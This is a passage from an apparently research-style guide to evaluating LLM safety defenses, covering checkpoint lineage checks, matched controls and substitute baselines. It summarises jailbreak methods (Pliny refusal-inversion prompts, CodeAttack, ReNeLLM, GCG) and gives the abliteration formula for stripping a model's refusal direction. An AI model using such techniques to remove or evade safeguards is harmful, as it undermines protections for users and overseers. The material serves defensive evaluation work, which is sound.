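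3. Starting from that copy, change only the layers, then only the data. This would show which departure from the recipe does the damage.

The published WildChat result also limits how common the problem could be in everyday use. Zou and colleagues looked for improbable text as well as refusal phrases when counting refusals by models with circuit breakers, so the 6.2% refusal rate they reported for Llama-3 should include most garbled answers. Even if the method does cause the 77%, that figure describes requests that look harmful, and ordinary users may seldom see the problem.

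### Confirming the parent

Everything above assumes that Llama-3-8B-Instruct is the parent. For most public models, the evidence for the parent is a tag or description written by the uploader. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) used such tags to find about 2,700 descendants of four small models on Hugging Face. They narrowed the list with keywords and an automated review of the documentation, then read the most promising descriptions themselves. They scored each selected model and its instruction-tuned reference model on the same 15 benchmarks.

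Han and Takahashi compared eight models with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. One was the pretrained Llama-3.2-1B, which came before the instruction-tuned model, so fine-tuning that model can't explain any difference between the two. They chose it deliberately, to see whether their safety patch would work on such a model. Including it raises the average loss from 2.6 to 4.2 points overall and from 0.6 to 4.8 points on resistance to cyber misuse. A researcher who wants to know what fine-tuning does to the instruction-tuned model should use the lower figures.

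Another of the eight, Aegis-SFT-DPO, has nearly the same pattern of losses as the pretrained model. Its developers may have started from the pretrained model, or their training may have removed the same abilities from the instruction-tuned one. We can often tell which happened from the weights, but not from benchmark scores.

If both sets of weights are public, a researcher can subtract one from the other. Zou and colleagues trained add-ons only in layers 0 to 20, and Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, numbered from 0. Layers 21 to 31 of their hardened model should therefore match its true parent's, unless someone changed the numerical precision when saving the files. Comparing the hardened model with the pretrained Llama-3-8B should show differences in those layers too, because Meta post-trained the model before Zou and colleagues hardened it.

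This check doesn't work for AnchorRep, which changes every layer, but its add-on leaves another kind of trace. Like Meta-SecAlign's, it is the product of two small matrices, so for each weight matrix

rank(hardened weights − parent weights) ≤ r

where r is the size of the add-on. The rank counts the independent directions in which a matrix has changed. AnchorRep's r is 32, while the matrices it modifies have thousands of rows and columns. Rounding adds a little noise, so in practice a researcher would look for no more than 32 large components and a sharp drop after them. Subtracting the wrong parent would usually leave many more.

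A file hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and in practice it changes if any part of the file changes. Matching hashes show that two laboratories used the same file, but not that it is the right parent. Two copies of the same model at different precisions will have different hashes. The hashes need to cover the tokenizer and settings files as well as the weights, since someone could download the right circuit-breakers weights and still have the stop-token problem.

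### A validation procedure

A researcher can make most of the following checks before starting the main experiment.

| Check | What to do | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage | Subtract the supposed parent's weights from the hardened model's | A relative or a pretrained model standing in for the parent |
| File hashes | Record a hash for every weight, tokenizer and settings file | A damaged download, or a file replaced under the same name |
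| Tokenizer and stop tokens | Compare the files and read some raw output with the special tokens left in | Answers that run on or end early |
| Chat template | Convert one conversation into tokens for each model and compare the lists | Missing or duplicated markers, which can make a model treat a request as text to continue |
| System prompt | Read the complete input, including anything the template adds | A default instruction that only one model receives |
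| Precision | Load both models at the same precision and compare it with the published setting | A compressed copy passing for the original |
| Sampling | Use the same randomness settings and length limit for both | A difference caused by how the software picks words |
| Response length | Report the mean length and the share of responses that reach the limit | Scores raised by padding or lowered by truncation |
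| Published scores | Run the parent on a test with a known result, using the original judge | Faults that affect both models equally |
| One session | Generate and judge both models' responses together | Changes in software, hardware or judge between runs |

Some differences in packaging are deliberate, such as the role for untrusted data in Meta-SecAlign's chat template. The simplest solution is to give both models the new packaging, as Chen and colleagues did. If that isn't possible, testing the parent in both kinds of packaging at least shows how much the packaging changes the parent's scores.

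Reproducing published scores can reveal a shared fault that comparing the two models may miss. If the software gives both models the same faulty chat template, they will still look comparable, but the parent will probably fall short of its published score. Wertheizer and colleagues' experiment would have failed this check, because they measured 6.44 for a parent that Zou and colleagues had scored at 8.05. The most likely reason is a different judge, though the 512-token limit also cut off 36 of the parent's answers. Rescoring the saved answers with the original judge would show how much of the gap the judge explains.

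Their figures also give a small example of why both models should run in one session. They report that the retrained copy's MT-Bench score changed by −0.18, but its score of 6.24 is 0.20 below the parent's 6.44. The −0.18 matches a parent score of 6.42, which appears elsewhere in the paper. The discrepancy is trivial here, but it would matter more for a defense whose whole effect on quality was a few hundredths of a point, such as the 0.05 that Zou and colleagues measured.

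Another easy test is to run the parent through the whole experiment twice, labeling it "hardened" the second time. With randomness turned off, the two sets of scores should be almost identical, and any sizable gap comes from the experiment itself. If the defense is stored as a separate add-on, the researcher can instead load it at zero strength for the second run, which also confirms that the software is applying the add-on to the right parent.

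### Models behind an API

Many models are available only through an API, a service that accepts prompts and returns text, so the researcher can't hash the files or subtract the weights. The provider may also add a system prompt, filter the output or run a compressed version to save money. The researcher can only compare the returned text with text from a trusted source.

For an open model hosted by another company, the trusted source is a copy that the researcher runs privately. Exact matching is too strict, because small numerical differences between computers can change a word even with randomness turned off. A better approach is to sample several responses to each prompt from both sources and ask whether the two groups differ more than chance would allow. Call the API's responses A and the private copy's responses B. One measure of the difference is

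D = S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2 × S(A, B)

S is the average similarity between two different responses to the same prompt, measured, for example, as the share of their first 50 characters that match position by position. If both sources serve the same model in the same way, a response from A should resemble those from B as much as it resembles the others from A, so D should be close to zero. If the models differ, responses from different sources will usually be less alike than responses from the same source, making D larger.

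To test whether chance could explain D, the researcher pools the responses to each prompt, divides them at random into two new groups and recalculates D. If only 4 of 999 random divisions give a value at least as large as the original, the p-value is (4 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.005, so chance is a poor explanation.

A test that finds no difference is less conclusive than one that finds a difference, since it covers only the prompts used. If an altered model behaves differently on 1 prompt in 100, a test with 20 random prompts has about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of missing the difference. The prompts should come from the planned experiment, including its attacks, because a filter for harmful requests might never activate on questions about cooking.

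Researchers have no private copy of a closed model, so they can only compare today's responses with earlier ones from the same API. This may show that the service has changed, but it can't show which model it runs. Anyone who now uses GPT-5-Mini as a control for the method in *IH-Challenge* has this problem. They could check whether it still scores 88% on CyberSecEval 2, as the parent model did when Guo and colleagues tested it, but different models can get the same score.

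Providers can also update a model without changing its name. Suppose a researcher tests the parent on Monday, the provider adds a filter on Wednesday, and the researcher tests the hardened model on Friday. Any attacks the filter stops will count in favor of the defense. Using a dated version, where the provider offers one, reduces this risk, but the researcher still depends on the provider not to change it.

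Alternating requests between the two models is safer, because an update to the whole service then affects both models' results. Alternating doesn't help if the provider updates only one of the models. To detect that, the researcher can send both models a fixed set of prompts at the start, during the experiment and at the end, and apply the same test to the responses. Frequent testing needs a stricter threshold. With a 5% threshold, 30 independent daily tests of an unchanged model have a 79% chance of producing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95³⁰). Dividing the threshold by the number of tests, to about 0.17% here, brings the overall chance back to 5% or less.

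## Controls trained for the purpose

Even after confirming that both checkpoints are what they seem, a researcher may not know what effect the defensive content had, because the hardened model has also had more training than its parent. Researchers can separate the two effects with a matched control, made by training another copy of the parent for the same number of steps with the same settings.

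In an invented example, attacks succeed 40% of the time against the parent, 46% against the matched control and 12% against the hardened model:

total change = 12 − 40 = −28 points

effect of further training = 46 − 40 = +6 points

effect of defensive content = 12 − 46 = −34 points

The before-and-after comparison understates the effect of the defensive content, which also had to make up for 6 points of damage from the training. The comparison could also overstate that effect. If attacks succeeded against the matched control only 18% of the time, the defensive content would account for 6 of the 28 points, and training on harmless content would account for the other 22.

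Researchers can build a matched control in several ways.

| Control | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | Amount of training and its settings | Content, format and often the training objective |
| Text that imitates the defensive text | The above, plus format, length and style | Subject matter |
| Shuffled labels | Prompts, responses and training procedure | Which response goes with which prompt |
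| One ingredient left out | The rest of the defense | That ingredient |
| Twin trained from scratch | The whole training process | The data that the defense removes |

### Math problems in place of the defense

Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, used the simplest of these designs to test whether a defense against one risk makes another worse, as when a model trained to forget private data becomes more willing to help with crimes. They applied six defenses to three instruction-tuned models and compared each defended model with its parent on risks that the defense wasn't meant to affect. In 42 of the 97 comparisons they kept, the other risk rose by a statistically significant amount.

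For four of these increases, they also fine-tuned the parent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Each control matched its defended counterpart in learning rate, number of steps, examples per step and, broadly, which weights training could change. In the table, misuse is the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse. Privacy disagreement is how far the model's judgments about sharing personal information differ from people's. Percentages are changes relative to the parent's score.

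| Parent and defense | Risk | Parent | Math control | Defended model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, NPO (privacy) | Misuse | 0.37 | 0.35 (−5.8%) | 0.50 (+35.2%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Unbias (fairness) | Privacy disagreement | 0.30 | 0.26 (−12.5%) | 0.36 (+19.6%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Unbias (fairness) | Privacy disagreement | 0.32 | 0.38 (+10.1%) | 0.44 (+35.7%) |
| Gemma-2-2B-it, Task Vector (fairness) | Misuse | 0.19 | 0.23 (+19.9%) | 0.30 (+56.3%) |

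In the top two rows, math training lowered the risk and the defense raised it, so a comparison with the parent understates the harm. The defended Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.06 above its parent but 0.10 above the control. In the bottom two rows, both math training and the defense raised the risk. About a third of the increase on Gemma also appears in its control, and a researcher with only the parent would have attributed all of it to the defense.

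In the third row, the rise from 0.32 to 0.38 is about 18%, not 10.1%, so one of the published figures for that control must be wrong. Either way, the control's risk rose much less than the defended model's.

Meng and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't fully explain the four increases, but they don't claim to have ruled out every generic effect of changing a model's weights. That caution is justified because they used only one harmless dataset, and another might have moved the scores differently. The controls were also trained differently from some of the defenses. NPO makes a model less likely to produce certain texts, while fine-tuning on math makes it more likely to produce the solutions it was trained on. A closer control would use NPO to unlearn harmless texts. Training two models for the same number of steps at the same learning rate also doesn't guarantee that they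 end up equally far from their parent model.

Luck may also have inflated the defended models' scores, because the researchers picked these four cases after seeing that the defense had raised the risk. They didn't select the controls that way.

They also used a different kind of control to find where in the network the increases came from. In the NPO model, they identified 83 neurons that pushed the privacy risk and the misuse risk in opposite directions. Restoring these neurons to their values in the parent model reversed 94.8% of the rise in the probability of a compliant opening such as "Sure". Restoring random sets of 83 neurons, matched by layer and typical activity, reversed none of it, so the effect depends on which neurons are restored. In the smaller Unbias model, restoring the selected neurons reversed only 30.5% of the rise, so most of that increase must have another cause.

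### Control text that imitates the defensive text

Math problems differ from most defensive training data in subject, format, length and tone. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) also tried to match format, length and tone. Their defense is based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how its Claude models should behave. They had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 stories and advice conversations that show an AI acting on the constitution's principles. For the control, Claude Opus 5 wrote about the same number of stories and conversations based on an invented handbook on careful work, which covers subjects such as balancing thoroughness with economy and contains nothing about ethics or harm.

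Each collection contained roughly 45 million tokens. The researchers also looked for stock phrases that were more common in one collection than in the other. The control text used openings such as "This assistant" more often (60% against 11%), so the researchers reduced those openings to the lower rate.

They then trained small add-ons, called adapters, on each collection, using the pretrained version of Qwen3.5-4B, and attached them to the post-trained version for testing. One kind of adapter, the LoRA, is the same two-matrix add-on that Meta-SecAlign uses. The table gives the attack success rates for the LoRAs, calculated from the published changes and averaged over three training runs.

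| Attack | No adapter | Control adapter | Constitution adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense (asks how people used to do something) | 35.2% | 14.3% | 4.7% |
| CodeAttack (hides the request in unfinished code) | 24.7% | 34.5% | 2.2% |
| ReNeLLM (hides it in a task such as filling in a table) | 23.6% | 46.1% | 2.4% |
| Pliny (tells the model to invert its refusal) | 56.0% | 95.6% | 2.6% |

Training on a handbook about careful work made three of the four attacks more successful. Against the Pliny prompts, the constitution adapter lowered attack success by 53 points compared with the undefended model and by 93 points compared with the control.

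The past-tense attack shows the opposite pattern. The control adapter alone cut the attack's success rate by 21 points, over two thirds of the 30-point reduction from the constitution adapter. Much of the protection against this attack may therefore not come from the constitution.

The effect of the control text also depended on the kind of adapter. Lowet and Kurzeja trained a second kind, which leaves the weights unchanged and adds learned directions to the model's internal activity. Trained on the same control text, this adapter made the past-tense attack about 13 points more successful, whereas the LoRA had made it 21 points less successful. A matched control for one method may therefore not work for another, even if the training text is identical.

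A control that weakens safety this much may not be neutral. The model may have learned from the handbook that it should never refuse. If so, subtracting the control adapters' changes instead of adding them should make the model refuse more. The researchers tried this, and it also weakened the model's defenses. That fits the view that almost any change to the model's weights after post-training can disturb its refusals.

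The control has a second use in this study, as part of the defense. Subtracting the control adapter from the constitution adapter should cancel what the two have in common, such as a writing style:

change in weights = B_C A_C − B_K A_K

Here A and B are the two small matrices of each LoRA, C stands for the constitution and K for the control. ActorAttack, which works toward a harmful request over many turns, succeeded 95% of the time on the undefended model. The constitution adapter cut that rate by 18 points, and the combined adapter cut it by 36. On the past-tense attack, where the control adapter had helped, subtracting it shrank the reduction in success from 30 points to 22.

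The effects of two changes to a model's weights aren't necessarily additive, so the combined adapter may not isolate the defensive content. Its scores therefore can't replace a comparison between the constitution model and the control.

### Shuffled labels

A control can also use the same prompts and responses as the model under study, but with the responses moved to different prompts. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*, used this design to study how abilities pass between models, not to test a defense. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the teacher, to write better code. They then collected everyday prompts on which the original model was almost evenly split between two words, such as "tie" and "jacket", and had the teacher choose. They trained another copy of the original, the student, on 5,664 of these choices.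 The student then solved 51.22% of the programming problems in HumanEval+, the same share as the teacher, though this training included no code.

Training on thousands of one-word answers might improve a model's scores for other reasons, so the researchers trained controls on the same prompts with different answers.

| Source of the control's answers | HumanEval+ score | Student's lead |
|---|---|---|
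| The teacher's answers, reassigned under strict matching | 45.88% | 5.34 points |
| The teacher's choices, shuffled freely | 46.19% | 5.03 points |
| The original model's own choices | 46.65% | 4.57 points |
| Random choices at the teacher's overall rate | 45.12% | 6.71 points |

The last row comes from a single training run and uses a different student, which scored 51.83%.

The strict version is the most informative. It keeps the same collection of answer words and, within each band of difficulty, the same number of disagreements with the original model. The student's lead over this control must therefore come from which word was paired with which prompt, rather than from the prompts, the words or how often the teacher disagreed with the original. The 95% confidence interval for the lead is 1.22 to 9.60 points, so the lead could be small.

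Either word was a reasonable answer to these prompts, so the shuffled control learned nothing bad. Shuffling is harder to use with a defense. If a researcher shuffles the responses in a refusal-training set, some harmless requests will be paired with refusals, and some harmful ones with helpful answers to other questions. The control may then become less safe than a model with no further training, which would exaggerate the benefit of the defense. Shuffling the refusals only among the harmful requests would avoid this problem, but it would test only whether a refusal has to fit the request.

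### Leaving out one ingredient

When a defense has several parts, a control can show what one of them contributes. Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, defends against people who download an open model and edit its weights to stop it refusing. The edit estimates a direction, r, that separates the model's internal activity on harmful requests from its activity on harmless ones. It then removes that direction from each weight matrix W that writes to this activity:

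new W = W − r rᵀ W

The defense trains the model to behave normally until someone makes the edit, and then to give plausible answers with critical mistakes. It doesn't try to prevent the edit. The training software simulates the edit so that the model learns to give the mistaken answers only when edited.

To test whether simulating the edit mattered, Russinovich trained Qwen3-14B to print a harmless marker in response to certain prompts. One group learned the marker with the simulated edit on and the other with it off. The rest of the training was the same, including the terms that preserved normal behavior before the edit. Each group had three training runs, each tested on 101 prompts the model hadn't seen.

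| How the model learned the marker | Marker rate before a real edit | Marker rate after a real edit |
|---|---|---|
| With the simulated edit | 0.55% | 99.98% |
| Without it (control) | 78.31% | 0.14% |

The 78.31% shows that the control learned the marker, and the 0.14% after the edit shows that the edit then suppressed it. Without the first figure, the second could mean that ordinary training had failed to teach the marker.

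This experiment is good evidence that the simulation ties a behavior to the edited state. It doesn't measure how much the simulation contributes to the full defense, where the model has to learn convincing mistakes instead of a fixed string. Russinovich tested the full defense by editing each hardened model and its parent, then comparing the two. In the seven hardened models that met the preset criteria, judges found fatal flaws in 51–90% of answers to hazardous requests, 27–84 percentage points more than in the edited parents. Those differences include the effects of all the defense's ingredients and of the further training.

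### Placebos for defenses that act during training

Some defenses protect a model while it learns from bad data. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) studied two that add something during training and remove it afterward. One adds a prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, and the other adds a vector with the same effect to the model's internal activity. Because the trait is already supplied, training builds less of it into the weights.

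The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious advice and had a judge model rate its answers for evil on a scale of 0 to 100. The useful control is a model fine-tuned on the same advice without a defense. It scored 91.9, compared with 31.5 for the model defended with prompts and 37.5 for the one defended with a vector. The original model would be a poor control because it never saw the malicious advice, so comparing the defended models with it would make the defenses look harmful.

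That control doesn't show whether the content of the prompt or vector matters. Perhaps any addition would work, because the model would learn to be evil only when the addition is present. To test this, Grant and colleagues used additions unrelated to evil.

| Addition during training | Share of the undefended model's evil score that remained |
|---|---|
| Random vector of the same size | 98% |
| Vector for sycophancy (flattering the user) | 95% |
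| Random sentences | 97% |
| Neutral instructions | 95% |
| Prompts that ask for sycophancy | 66% on average |

Most of the placebos had almost no effect, so the content matters. But the evil score ranged from 12.1 to 84.0 across different sycophancy prompts. A researcher who tried only one could have concluded either that an unrelated prompt works very well or that it hardly works at all.

### Checking that the control learned something

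A defense could also keep a model from becoming evil by preventing it from learning anything. Grant and colleagues checked for this by rewriting the malicious advice in capital letters. A selective defense should block the malice but still let the model learn to write in capitals. Without a defense, the model's output was 99.4% uppercase. The researchers chose a prompt strength that preserved at least half of this (54.8%), then the vector strength that came closest to the same rate (50.8%). Stronger settings removed nearly all the evil but also stopped the model from learning to use capitals.

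The half-way threshold makes sense only because the undefended model learned the capitals so well. If its output had been 2% uppercase, the threshold would have been 1%, and ordinary prose has at least that many capitals. Every defense would then have passed, including one that prevented all learning. The researcher would have had to find a harmless habit that the undefended model does pick up before using it to set the strength of a defense.

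Grant and colleagues also studied pirate speech, capital letters and optimism, but for these traits they ran the two defenses at their default strengths instead of matching them. These comparisons are therefore weaker, since one defense may have been set higher than the other.

The same question applies to the other controls. Meng and colleagues report how risky their math-trained models became but not how well those models did at math. If a control had learned little, its small change in risk would be weak evidence about fine-tuning in general.

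Lowet and Kurzeja matched their texts closely but not the length of training. They allowed up to 16 passes through each collection and ended a run early if the model stopped getting better at predicting held-out constitution documents. They used the same documents to decide when to stop the control runs, reasoning that a control should pick up the shared style without learning too much about careful work. All the constitution runs reached the 16-pass limit, while all the control runs stopped early. The models behind the 93-point gap on the Pliny prompts therefore differ in amount of training as well as in training text. Testing a constitution adapter saved at the step where the control stopped would show how much the extra training matters.

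A researcher can guard against most of these problems by publishing a few more numbers about the control: its score on the task it was meant to learn, the number of steps it completed and how far its weights moved. A simple measure of that distance is the square root of the summed squared changes,

distance = √ Σ (control weight − parent weight)²

calculated in the same way for the hardened model. If the control moved a tenth as far, it probably says little about what the hardened model's training would have done without the defensive content. Equal distances don't prove that the match is good, because some directions affect safety much more than others.

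### Twins trained from scratch

If developers filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, the only checkpoint from before the defense is a set of random weights, which is not a useful control. The control has to be a second model trained from scratch in the same way but on unfiltered data.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained such twins for *Deep Ignorance*. Their filters removed text that could help someone make a biological weapon. They used a list of technical terms to flag suspect documents, and in some versions they then used a classifier to choose which of those to remove. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on filtered and unfiltered data, using about 550 billion tokens for each.

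The filtered models knew much less about biological threats than their unfiltered twin, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times what defenses added after pretraining could withstand.

Filtering adds no training, so further training can't explain the difference between a filtered model and its unfiltered twin. But that difference includes the effects of everything else the filter changed. Filtering by a list of technical terms also removes harmless biology documents, and if developers replace them to keep the amount of text constant, the filtered model learns from the replacements too.

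O'Brien and colleagues also crossed filtering with later defenses, including circuit breakers. A crossed design has four kinds of model: one with neither defense, one with each defense alone and one with both. With S as a risk score, researchers can then calculate

interaction = [S(both) − S(filtering only)] − [S(later defense only) − S(neither)]

If the result is zero, the later defense lowers the risk by the same amount whether or not the developers filtered the data. Testing a filtered model before and after adding circuit breakers would give only the first bracket.

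Crossing the two defenses was useful because they have different weaknesses. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt, for example through a search tool. Circuit breakers gave some protection then, but were much easier to remove by fine-tuning.

Twins are expensive. A common rule of thumb puts the computation for pretraining at six operations per parameter per token:

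6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations

A processor that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 16,000 hours to train one such model. By comparison, training Meta-SecAlign's adapter for a model ten times the size took 56 processor-hours. Because full training takes so much computation, researchers can seldom train several models for each condition. They therefore can't easily tell the effect of a filter from the variation between training runs.

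The results may not carry over to much larger models either. A more capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from the ordinary science that remains in its training data, and 6.9 billion parameters is small by current standards.

Russinovich points out that filtering also doesn't help with models that already exist. The twin design has the same limit in practice. Outsiders can't train an exact twin of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, whatever their budget, because Meta hasn't published the training data.

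## When the parent checkpoint is missing or different

Before-and-after comparisons and matched controls both require the parent checkpoint. A researcher who can't get it has to use a nearby baseline, which differs from the parent in ways outsiders often can't find out.

Developers often don't release the parent checkpoint. Companies that sell access to a model usually keep the weights private and offer only the finished version. Developers who publish weights often release the pretrained model and the finished assistant but none of the checkpoints in between, so if they added a defense partway through post-training, outsiders can't test the model as it was just before.

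Companies also replace models, sometimes without changing the name. In the August 2026 update to the GPT-5.6 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety), OpenAI announced a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT subscribers, while its coding tool Codex kept the July version. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI warns that its scores for earlier models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from the scores published at launch. A researcher who copies a parent's score from an old report may be using the score of a version that nobody can test any more.

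Sometimes the parent is available but unsuitable as a baseline. If developers teach a model to follow instructions and resist attacks in the same training run, its parent is a pretrained base model. If we compared the two, we would attribute everything the model learned about being an assistant to the defense.

### What a substitute adds to the difference

Let A be a model's attack success rate. The equation given earlier for a pretrained control holds for any nearby baseline:

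A(hardened) − A(nearby) = [A(hardened) − A(parent)] + [A(parent) − A(nearby)]

The researcher can measure A(hardened) − A(nearby) but wants to know A(hardened) − A(parent), the change since the parent. The two differ by A(parent) − A(nearby), the substitution gap, which nobody can measure without the parent.

Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time against a hardened model and 40% against a nearby baseline, a measured difference of 30 points. If the parent's rate was 35%, hardening lowered it by 25 points and the other 5 points are the substitution gap. If the parent's rate was 15%, hardening lowered it by only 5 points.

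A substitute that is easier to attack than the parent makes the defense look better than it is, and one that is harder to attack makes it look worse. The same equation applies to utility and over-refusal, and a substitute can be close to the parent on one measure and far from it on another.

### The pretrained base model

The pretrained base model is often the easiest substitute to find, but it usually exaggerates the benefit of a defense because it lacks the parent's ordinary safety training. Han and Takahashi found that the pretrained Llama-3.2-1B scored 17.5 points below the instruction-tuned version on resisting misuse and 34.5 points below it on resisting cyber misuse.

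Pretrained models can have some safety behavior, though. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful instructions to three pretrained models and their chat versions. The pretrained models refused 48% on average, and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests. A researcher who assumed that pretrained models refuse nothing would credit post-training with a 90-point increase in refusals of harmful instructions instead of 42.

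In two of the models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, post-training seems to have strengthened a refusal mechanism that the pretrained model already had. Kissane and colleagues found the chat model's refusal direction, which is removed by the edit Russinovich defends against. When they removed this direction from the pretrained model's activations, the pretrained model almost stopped refusing.

One possible reason is that the pretraining data included text written by ChatGPT. That can't easily explain the third model, LLaMA 1 7B, whose developers collected their web data before ChatGPT's release. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but more bluntly than its chat version did. Commenters on the post pointed out that developers also filter unsafe text out of pretraining data or add examples of instructions to it. Kissane and colleagues accept this as a limitation of their study.

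The refusal rate of a pretrained model also depends heavily on the prompt. A reply in the same discussion reports that Pythia 12B, an older pretrained model, refused 13% of the harmful requests. With a system prompt that described a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though often by claiming that it didn't understand or couldn't help. A researcher could therefore get very different refusal rates from this control by changing a sentence of the prompt.

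Some developers now build defenses into pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes models that learn to mark harmful text with a special token, and a generation method that stops the response when this token appears. Intervening earlier in pretraining led to fewer refusals of harmless requests. If a later defense were added to such a model, the pretrained control would already contain part of the protection, so the comparison would measure only the effect of the later defense.

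The usual bias can reverse when the parent is very compliant. A pretrained control could then make a defense look less effective than it is, particularly if the pretrained model often fails to give a usable answer. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests, so it refused at most about 30%. Kissane and colleagues measured a higher refusal rate, 48%, for pretrained models, although the two studies used different models and tests.

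### A sibling that people mistook for the parent

A sibling is another model made from the same earlier checkpoint. It can be a better control than a pretrained model because it also works as an assistant, but it has its own post-training.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, had to choose such a control for a defense called R2D2. The defense works against GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of tokens to add to a harmful request. During training, a program keeps improving 180 attacks against the current version of the model, and the model learns to resist them:

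total loss = away loss + toward loss + ordinary fine-tuning loss

away loss = −log(1 − probability of the harmful response)

toward loss = −log(probability of a fixed refusal)

The ordinary fine-tuning loss comes from UltraChat, a set of conversations that teaches the model to be an assistant.

Mazeika and colleagues ran this training for 500 steps, starting from the pretrained Mistral 7B. They called the result "Zephyr 7B + R2D2" because they used the training code from Zephyr, a chat model, and they chose Zephyr 7B as its "natural comparison". Zephyr 7B Beta is a sibling of this model, although the name suggests it is the parent. Other developers had made it from Mistral 7B with instruction tuning followed by preference training.

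*Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (Vega, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares R2D2 and two models with circuit breakers to "the original model before fine-tuning". It uses the parent for each circuit-breaker model, but for R2D2 it uses Zephyr 7B Beta, which is not the parent. Of the three differences in the paper's chart, only R2D2's therefore includes the gap between the substitute and the actual parent.

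R2D2 resisted every attack in HarmBench better than Zephyr did. Part of that advantage could come from Zephyr's preference training, which R2D2 never had. If that training made Zephyr more willing to comply, the comparison overstates the benefit of R2D2. This is plausible, since Vega and colleagues list Zephyr among the models without explicit safety training, but the two models' scores alone aren't enough to confirm it.

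A matched control would be Mistral 7B trained for the same 500 steps with only the ordinary fine-tuning loss. Using the true parent, the pretrained Mistral 7B, would not have solved the problem because it isn't an assistant.

For utility, Mazeika and colleagues switched to a different control. R2D2 scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, Mistral's own chat model, scored 6.5. They conclude that the defense can greatly improve robustness while preserving general performance. But they measured the gain in robustness against one model and the loss in quality against another, so the two figures don't describe a trade-off in any single model. Reporting Zephyr's MT-Bench score as well would at least have given both comparisons the same control.

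### Choosing among siblings

The same study offers some guidance on which related models make good substitutes. Mazeika and colleagues tested six model families, with sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and found that attack success varied little between sizes within a family but a great deal between families. They infer that training data and methods matter far more than size.

This suggests looking for a model with similar post-training, even if its weights differ. If the missing parent is a 70-billion-parameter assistant, the 8-billion-parameter assistant from the same developer and series may be a closer stand-in on attack success than another team's version of the 70-billion-parameter model. The smaller model would be a poor stand-in on utility, where size matters a lot. HarmBench counts a response as a successful attack if the model clearly tried to comply, even if its answer contains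 mistakes. Under a stricter criterion, a small model might look safer only because it is less able to do harm.

Official releases from different developers are much less interchangeable. *Refuse without Refusal* reports that refusal varied substantially among the instruction-tuned versions of the models it studied. The developers hadn't disclosed how they trained those versions, so the researchers couldn't separate the effects of their own experiments from those of the developers' methods. They used pretrained models for their main experiments and did the later training themselves.

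Anyone who is developing a defense and has the computing power can use that approach. It replaces the missing parent with a new one whose history the researcher knows. It can't recover the parent of a model that someone else has already hardened.

### Community models with the refusals removed

Some people remove the refusal direction from a public model's weights, an edit often called abliteration, and share the result. These models are attractive controls because their names suggest they have no protection.

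Comparing a hardened model with an abliterated model instead of its parent should exaggerate the benefit of the defense, because abliteration removes the refusals the parent already had.

It is hard to predict how much an abliterated control will exaggerate the effect of hardening. Han and Takahashi tested an abliterated version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that scored only 1.9 points lower than the original on resisting misuse and 0.7 points higher on resisting cyber misuse. Its general ability score also fell by 1.9 points. Either the edit left most of the refusals in place, or the original refused too few of these requests for the edit to make much difference. In both cases, someone who took the model's name as proof that it was undefended would misunderstand what the control represents.

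The effect of abliteration also depends on how a model was pretrained. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025), abliteration generally reduced refusals of harmful prompts, but models kept more of their refusals if their pretraining combined filtering out unsafe text, rewriting text, tagging it and adding examples of refusals. The same edit can therefore produce a weakly defended control from one model and a fairly safe one from another. Researchers should measure and report an abliterated control's refusal rate before using it.

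### Helpful-only versions

Developers can make a better undefended control than outsiders can by training a helpful-only model, which answers requests without regard to harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes such a model as a version "which does not include any safeguards".

The card compares the helpful-only version with the finished model on a test of running influence campaigns, such as coordinated efforts to manipulate public opinion. The finished model refused the tasks. The helpful-only version attempted them but fell well short of the ability needed to run such a campaign by itself.

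Both results were needed. A refusal shows that the finished model won't do the task when asked, but not whether it could. The helpful-only version's poor performance suggests that an attacker who got past the refusals would still gain little, because the model lacks the ability. But the helpful-only test may still underestimate what the model could do for a determined attacker. A commenter on Kissane and colleagues' post argues that testers also need to fine-tune a helpful-only model toward the attacker's goal to bring out its full abilities.

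A helpful-only model is less useful for measuring one particular defense, because it lacks all the others as well. As with the sequences of defenses described earlier, the comparison measures their combined effect, so it is likely to exaggerate both how much the newest defense helps and how much over-refusal it causes. Some of the finished model's needless refusals probably came from earlier safety training.

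How the developer made the helpful-only version matters as well. The developer can leave out the safety training, or finish it and then train the refusals away. The second method gives the control more training than the model it is supposed to represent, and that extra training may not remove every refusal and can change other behavior. Outsiders usually can't check, because developers rarely release these versions.

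### Older models and other companies' models

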